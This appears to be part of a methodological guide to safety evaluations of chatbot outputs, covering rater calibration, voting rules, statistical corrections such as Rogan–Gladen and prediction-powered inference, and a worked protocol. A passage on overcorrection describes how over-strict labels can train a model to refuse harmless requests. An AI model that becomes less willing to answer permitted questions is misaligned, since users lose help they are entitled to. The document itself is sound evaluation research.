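### Before the rating starts

Some outputs shouldn't go to lay raters. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. The user has no bad intent, but a wrong answer could do a lot of harm, and a lay rater can't tell whether it is wrong.

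Sorting outputs by subject is easy but sends experts many harmless ones. If a fifth of 5,000 outputs concern health, money or law, and each takes five minutes to judge, the experts need 83 hours. Searching for specialist terms would reduce that time. Choi and colleagues compiled 2,646 such terms for their dataset from Wikipedia pages on finance, medicine and law. They used GPT-4o to remove terms unlikely to matter for safety, and three annotators approved the rest. Such a search should catch a request about hiding "haircuts", a financial term, but it would miss dangerous advice to feed grapes to a dog, because that advice contains no specialist terms.

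Experts can also write or check criteria for each prompt, so that testing 11 models on one prompt takes one set of criteria instead of 11 expert verdicts. Li and colleagues had a language model write their criteria, and expert reviewers found 251 of a sample of 252 reasonable and usable. But reviewers who are asked whether criteria are reasonable may not notice what is missing, and an omission makes every rater lenient on the same point.

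With good criteria, an evaluator may not need lay raters. RAND reports that in a small pilot, its best automated grader with a rubric did as well as non-experts, and sometimes better, for several orders of magnitude less time and money. If that holds for judgements of harm, the money for a lay panel might be better spent on extra expert verdicts.

Automated graders need checking too. In separate guidance on evaluations, Anthropic recommends calibrating them against expert labels, publishing the agreement, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. It also suggests considering a grader that is a different language model from the ones being tested. Agreement alone is not enough, since the *PowerBench* judge agreed with its annotators 90% of the time but missed every harmful response.

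Human raters can calibrate on scored examples. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to people with psychosis. The researchers consulted five clinicians on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response validates a delusion. They set aside three of their 19 user messages for practice and rewrote the definitions that raters had applied differently. Two raters then made 448 judgements each and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. This agreement shows only that the two raters read the criteria in the same way.

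The choice of practice examples also matters. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels given with strong confidence. The resulting 92 pairs had an estimated agreement of 77%. An evaluator could build a set of practice outputs the same way, but filtering for confidence removes borderline cases, so raters who do well on the set may do worse on real outputs.

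The instructions should also say how sure raters must be that an output is harmful before they flag it. If missing a harmful output is r times as bad as flagging a safe one, flagging is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1/(1 + r). An evaluator who considers a miss four times as bad could therefore tell raters to flag anything with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. This instruction is easy to add, but people may be poor at judging such odds, and it changes only their threshold for flagging, not their ability to tell harmful outputs from safe ones.

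Someone eventually has to judge the outputs that raters mark "cannot judge". Until then, the evaluator can report a range. If raters flag 8% of outputs and can't judge another 4%, the score is between 8% and 12%. Li and colleagues did something similar with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that labels some text "controversial". They scored it once with those labels counted as unsafe and once with them counted as safe. Raters paid per output may choose "cannot judge" to save time, so it's worth checking who uses it most.

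### Combining the votes

Majority voting can make a panel of lenient raters more lenient than its members. Suppose three raters each catch 40% of harmful outputs, and their errors are independent. At least two of them catch the same harmful output only 35.2% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³), so a majority vote catches fewer than a single rater would. If one flag is enough, the panel catches 78.4%, because it misses an output only when all three raters do (1 − 0.6³).

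The any-flag rule also increases false alarms. If each of the three raters clears 95% of safe outputs, all three clear a given safe output only about 86% of the time (0.95³). The table shows the effect on 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful.

| Rule | Harmful outputs caught, of 100 | Safe outputs flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 40 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 35 | 7 |
| Any flag | 78 | 128 |

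Majority voting helps when each rater catches more than half of the harm. Three raters who each catch 60% would catch 64.8% by majority.

Most of the outputs that the any-flag rule flags here are safe, so the rule is better for choosing which outputs experts should review than for deciding which are harmful. Experts would review about 207 outputs instead of 1,000 and could clear the 128 safe ones. To find any of the 22 harmful outputs that nobody flagged, they would also need to check a sample of the unflagged outputs.

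The any-flag rule helps only when raters miss different harmful outputs. If all three recognise the same 40% and lack the knowledge to spot the rest, the panel catches 40% whichever rule it uses. A fourth rater with the same background wouldn't help, but one with different expertise, such as a nurse, might.

Majority voting didn't help in Reese and colleagues' study either. They compared three language models with the consensus of their human raters. The models' majority vote reached a kappa of 0.74, slightly below the best single model's 0.75. The other two models scored 0.68 and 0.56, and together they could outvote the best one.

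Some voting rules discard outputs that every judge considers harmful because the judges disagree about the kind of harm. Choi and colleagues had three language models assign each item to a category of harm or to "unharmful", and kept an item only if at least two chose the same category. If one model called a text violent, another called it harassment and the third called it hate speech, the item was dropped, although all three considered it unsafe. This filter removed 4.8% of the specialist items. It is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but in an evaluation it would exclude harmful outputs. Evaluators can avoid this by counting votes on whether an output is harmful before they count votes on the category.

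### Adjusting the total for known error rates

An evaluator who knows how often raters err can correct the total without changing any labels. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is one minus the false-safe rate, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula from the two sources of flags. Raters flag a share of the harmful outputs, equal to the sensitivity, and a share of the safe ones, equal to one minus the specificity. Adding these gives the observed rate:

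observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Rater A from the earlier example flagged 16% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is therefore (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.20, which matches the true rate of 200 harmful outputs in 1,000.

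The formula assumes that the error rates stay the same from one set of outputs to the next. Suppose A's 60% is an average of 95% for abusive messages and 25% for bad medical advice, measured on an equal mix of the two. A now rates outputs from three new models. A fifth of each model's outputs are harmful, but the kinds of harm differ from model to model.

| Harmful outputs of the new model | Flagged by A | After correction | True rate |
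|---|---|---|---|
| Half abusive, half medical | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| All abusive | 23% | 33% | 20% |
| All medical | 9% | 7% | 20% |

For the last two models, the correction makes the score less accurate. The evaluator could correct each domain separately, but this requires expert labels in each one. It also works badly where raters know little. For medical advice, A's sensitivity and specificity give a denominator of only 0.20, so any error in the numerator becomes five times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

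When a model is very safe, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful and the evaluator believes that A wrongly flags 5% of safe outputs. The corrected rate is −2.6% if A actually flags 3% of safe outputs, and 4.6% if it flags 7%.

Impossible results like −2.6% occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct an automated judge of whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one set of film recommendations, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of automated transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover defects from an observed rate of zero.

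*Catching One in Five* also had to offer its other corrections as rough illustrations. Nobody had measured the judge's specificity, and its sensitivity of about 20% was for patterns of defects, while the flags were for single turns in a conversation. A safety evaluator would create the same mismatch by measuring sensitivity per conversation and counting flags per reply.

The corrected rate should therefore come with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance, which for harmful outputs is:

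[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n outputs and θ is the corrected rate. Se is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ harmful outputs, and Sp is the specificity, measured on m₀ safe ones. If experts labelled 100 harmful and 100 safe outputs for Rater A, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, so the corrected rate is 20% plus or minus 8 points. Having A rate a million outputs instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only to 7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels.

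In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals calculated roughly this way contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except where the two kinds of error canceled out.

That formula treats outputs as independent, but replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a similar problem with pairs of review comments on 82 scientific papers. It randomly resampled whole papers 10,000 times. Each time, it also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the limited number of labels used to estimate them, then applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A safety evaluator could do the same with prompts in place of papers.

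### Using a small expert sample

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts judge a random sample of the outputs in the evaluation, and the evaluator adds the average gap between experts and lay raters to the lay raters' overall score:

estimate = lay rate on all outputs + (expert rate on the sample − lay rate on the sample)

Suppose lay raters flag 8% of 5,000 outputs. In a random sample of 300 of these outputs, experts flag 14% and the lay raters flag 9%. The corrected estimate for the full set is 8% + (14% − 9%) = 13%. This is lower than the experts' 14% because the lay raters flagged slightly more in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more harm than the full set.

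To find the uncertainty, the evaluator scores each of the 300 outputs by how the verdicts differed. An output gets 1 if only the expert flagged it, −1 if only the lay raters did, and 0 if they agreed. The experts flagged 42 outputs and the lay raters 27. If they both flagged 21 of these, there are 21 scores of 1 and six of −1. The average score is 0.05, the five-point gap, and the variance is 27/300 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The standard error of the estimate is then approximately:

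√(0.0875/300 + 0.08 × 0.92/5,000) = 0.0175

The 95% margin of error is 3.4 points, so the true rate is probably between 9.6% and 16.4%. The experts' 300 verdicts alone would give 14%, with a margin of 3.9 points. The lay ratings add about as much information as 90 more expert verdicts would.

If the lay raters and experts had agreed on only four harmful outputs, the margin would be 5.1 points, which is worse than ignoring the lay raters. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by deciding how much weight to give them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* writes it in this form:

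estimate = expert rate on the sample + λ × (lay rate on all outputs − lay rate on the sample)

When λ is 1, the method is the same as the original, and when λ is 0, it uses only the expert ratings. This λ is unrelated to severity in the Rasch model. The evaluator picks the value that gives the smallest variance. With 21 agreements, λ is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 13.3% with a margin of 3.2 points. With four agreements, λ is close to 0, so the lay ratings barely affect the estimate.

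The experts have to judge without seeing the lay verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the automated judge's verdict, which pulls people's answers towards it. If experts saw the lay verdicts in a safety evaluation, the gap between the two groups would look smaller than it is, and the correction would be too weak.

The sample must also come from the outputs in the current evaluation. Suppose Rater A flagged 16% of an old model's outputs when 20% were harmful, a gap of four percentage points. The new model's outputs are 40% harmful, and A flags 27% of them. Adding the old gap gives 31%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 40% because A's error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But if the new model produces a different kind of harm, the old error rates will be wrong,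 as they were for the all-medical model, and only a fresh sample will help.

A fresh sample also gives more precise results for the same number of expert labels. The table shows the 95% margins of error for Rater A, assuming that 20% of outputs are harmful, experts judge a random 200 of them, and A can rate any number.

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.4 |
| Experts' verdicts alone | 5.5 |
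| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 4.4 |

Averaging the experts' verdicts alone would give the evaluator a better estimate than correcting A's ratings with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven automated judges they used to compare chatbots' answers on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The formula's main advantage is that one set of labels can be used for many models, provided the raters err in the same way on all of them.

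Rare harm is hard to measure with any method. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 300 will contain about three. Sampling flagged outputs at a higher rate than unflagged ones helps, as long as the evaluator then weights the two groups by their real sizes.

### Severity-adjusted scores

The Rasch model estimates each rater's severity from overlapping ratings. It then predicts how a rater of average severity would have rated each output, and the evaluator can use this prediction in place of the raw score. This adjustment matters most when different people rate different AI models.

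Suppose one crew flags 12% of Model X's outputs and another flags 27% of Model Y's, so X looks safer. Ratings of outputs they both saw show that X's crew is one log-odds unit more reluctant to flag than average, and Y's crew is one unit less reluctant. For simplicity, assume that all of a model's outputs are equally harmful. A rate of 12% is about −2 in log-odds, and adding one unit to correct for the crew's reluctance gives −1, or about 27%. Subtracting one unit for Y's crew lowers Y's rate from 27% to about 12%, so Y now looks safer.

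The adjustment takes little extra work, since the crews only have to rate some of the same outputs. But the adjusted scores will still be lenient if the whole panel is. The evaluator can fix this by having experts rate some of the shared outputs too, then setting the experts' average severity to zero instead of the panel's.

Even then, a single severity can't describe a rater who recognises one kind of harm well and another badly. Because Rater A flags less than the experts do, the model would raise all of A's scores by the same amount. The scores for abusive messages, which A had judged well, would become too high, and those for medical advice would still be too low. The evaluator could estimate a separate severity for each domain, but this needs more shared ratings and still wouldn't show which pieces of medical advice were dangerous.

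### When a correction goes too far

Making raters stricter can lead them to flag harmless answers. A chatbot that correctly explains how much paracetamol is safe helps the user, so a rater who flags the answer to be careful is making a mistake. The mistake matters more if a developer trains the model to avoid whatever raters flagged. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and three raters use the any-flag rule with the error rates above. They would flag about 16 harmful outputs and 140 safe ones, so about nine in ten of the flagged examples would teach the model to avoid something harmless.

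Criteria can also be too strict. Reese and colleagues ask whether a response gives any actionable advice, because nobody has yet shown that language models can give safe, clinically appropriate advice to people with psychosis. That is a defensible precaution for this group, but most of the useful answers chatbots give to other people would fail the same criterion.

One protection is to rate usefulness separately from harm. Li and colleagues score each response from 0 to 3 for how well it fulfils the request, and a bare refusal gets 1. If a new model's harm rate and usefulness score both fall, the developer can check whether the model became safer or just less willing to answer.

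Adjusting the total doesn't mark any particular answer as harmful, but it can still overestimate how many answers are harmful. If the evaluator thinks Rater A's sensitivity is 40% when it is really 60%, the Rogan–Gladen formula turns the observed 16% into 31% instead of 20%. The evaluator could underestimate sensitivity this way if the test items were harder to judge than ordinary outputs, or if the experts who labelled them were too severe.

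Prediction-powered inference corrects the estimate to the experts' standard, however strict or lenient that is. In the example above, if a more permissive group of experts had flagged 10% of the sample instead of 14%, the estimate would have been 9% instead of 13%. When experts disagree about what is harmful, the evaluator should calculate the score under both the strictest and the most permissive reasonable standards. In this example, the lay raters' uncorrected 8% would be too low under either standard.

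The risk of overcorrecting is a reason to measure false alarms as carefully as missed harms, but it doesn't justify leaving lenient scores uncorrected. Anyone who uses an uncorrected score is also assuming that the raters' missed harms and false alarms cancel out.

### A worked protocol

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 chatbot replies, a panel of lay raters, and enough money for 600 expert verdicts. The steps below would suit most evaluations of this size.

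1. Experts define harm and check the criteria for each prompt. The instructions tell raters to flag a reply if there is at least a one in five chance that it is harmful.
2. Raters practise on harmful and safe replies that experts have scored, including borderline ones. They then judge a second scored set, which shows the evaluator their false-safe and false-alarm rates in each domain. Raters who do badly in one domain don't rate it.
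3. Three raters judge each reply separately, without knowing which model wrote it. They can answer "harmful", "safe" or "cannot judge". A majority calls 5% of the replies harmful.
4. The evaluator makes a referred pile of every reply that anyone flagged or couldn't judge, along with any that contain specialist terms. This pile has 900 replies. The other 4,100 go in a passed pile.
5. Experts judge a random 300 replies from each pile without seeing the lay verdicts. They find 150 harmful replies in the referred sample (50%) and 12 in the passed sample (4%).
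6. The evaluator weights these results by the size of each pile: 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 4% = 12.3%.

The 95% margin is 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 if the experts had judged 600 replies chosen at random from all 5,000. About three-quarters of the remaining uncertainty comes from the passed pile, so if experts judge more replies, most should come from that pile. It contains an estimated 164 harmful replies that no lay rater flagged. An evaluator who had sent experts only the referred replies would have reported 9%.

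If the developer wants to train on the labels, experts should first judge the other 600 replies in the referred pile. The 150 replies in the sample that experts judged safe are also useful, because they show what lay raters wrongly object to.

The evaluator would publish a harm rate of 12.3%, with an interval from 10.2% to 14.4%, next to the lay majority's 5%. Readers also need to know the raters' exact instructions, the voting rule, who the raters and experts were, and how the evaluator handled "cannot judge" answers and drew the expert sample. If two experts judged some of the same replies, the evaluator should also report their disagreements.

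A safety evaluation should report separate counts of missed harms and false alarms for each domain. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made eight false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. A reader who saw only that rate would not know the judge had made 24 errors. With separate counts, other researchers can also recalculate the score for a model that causes different kinds of harm.
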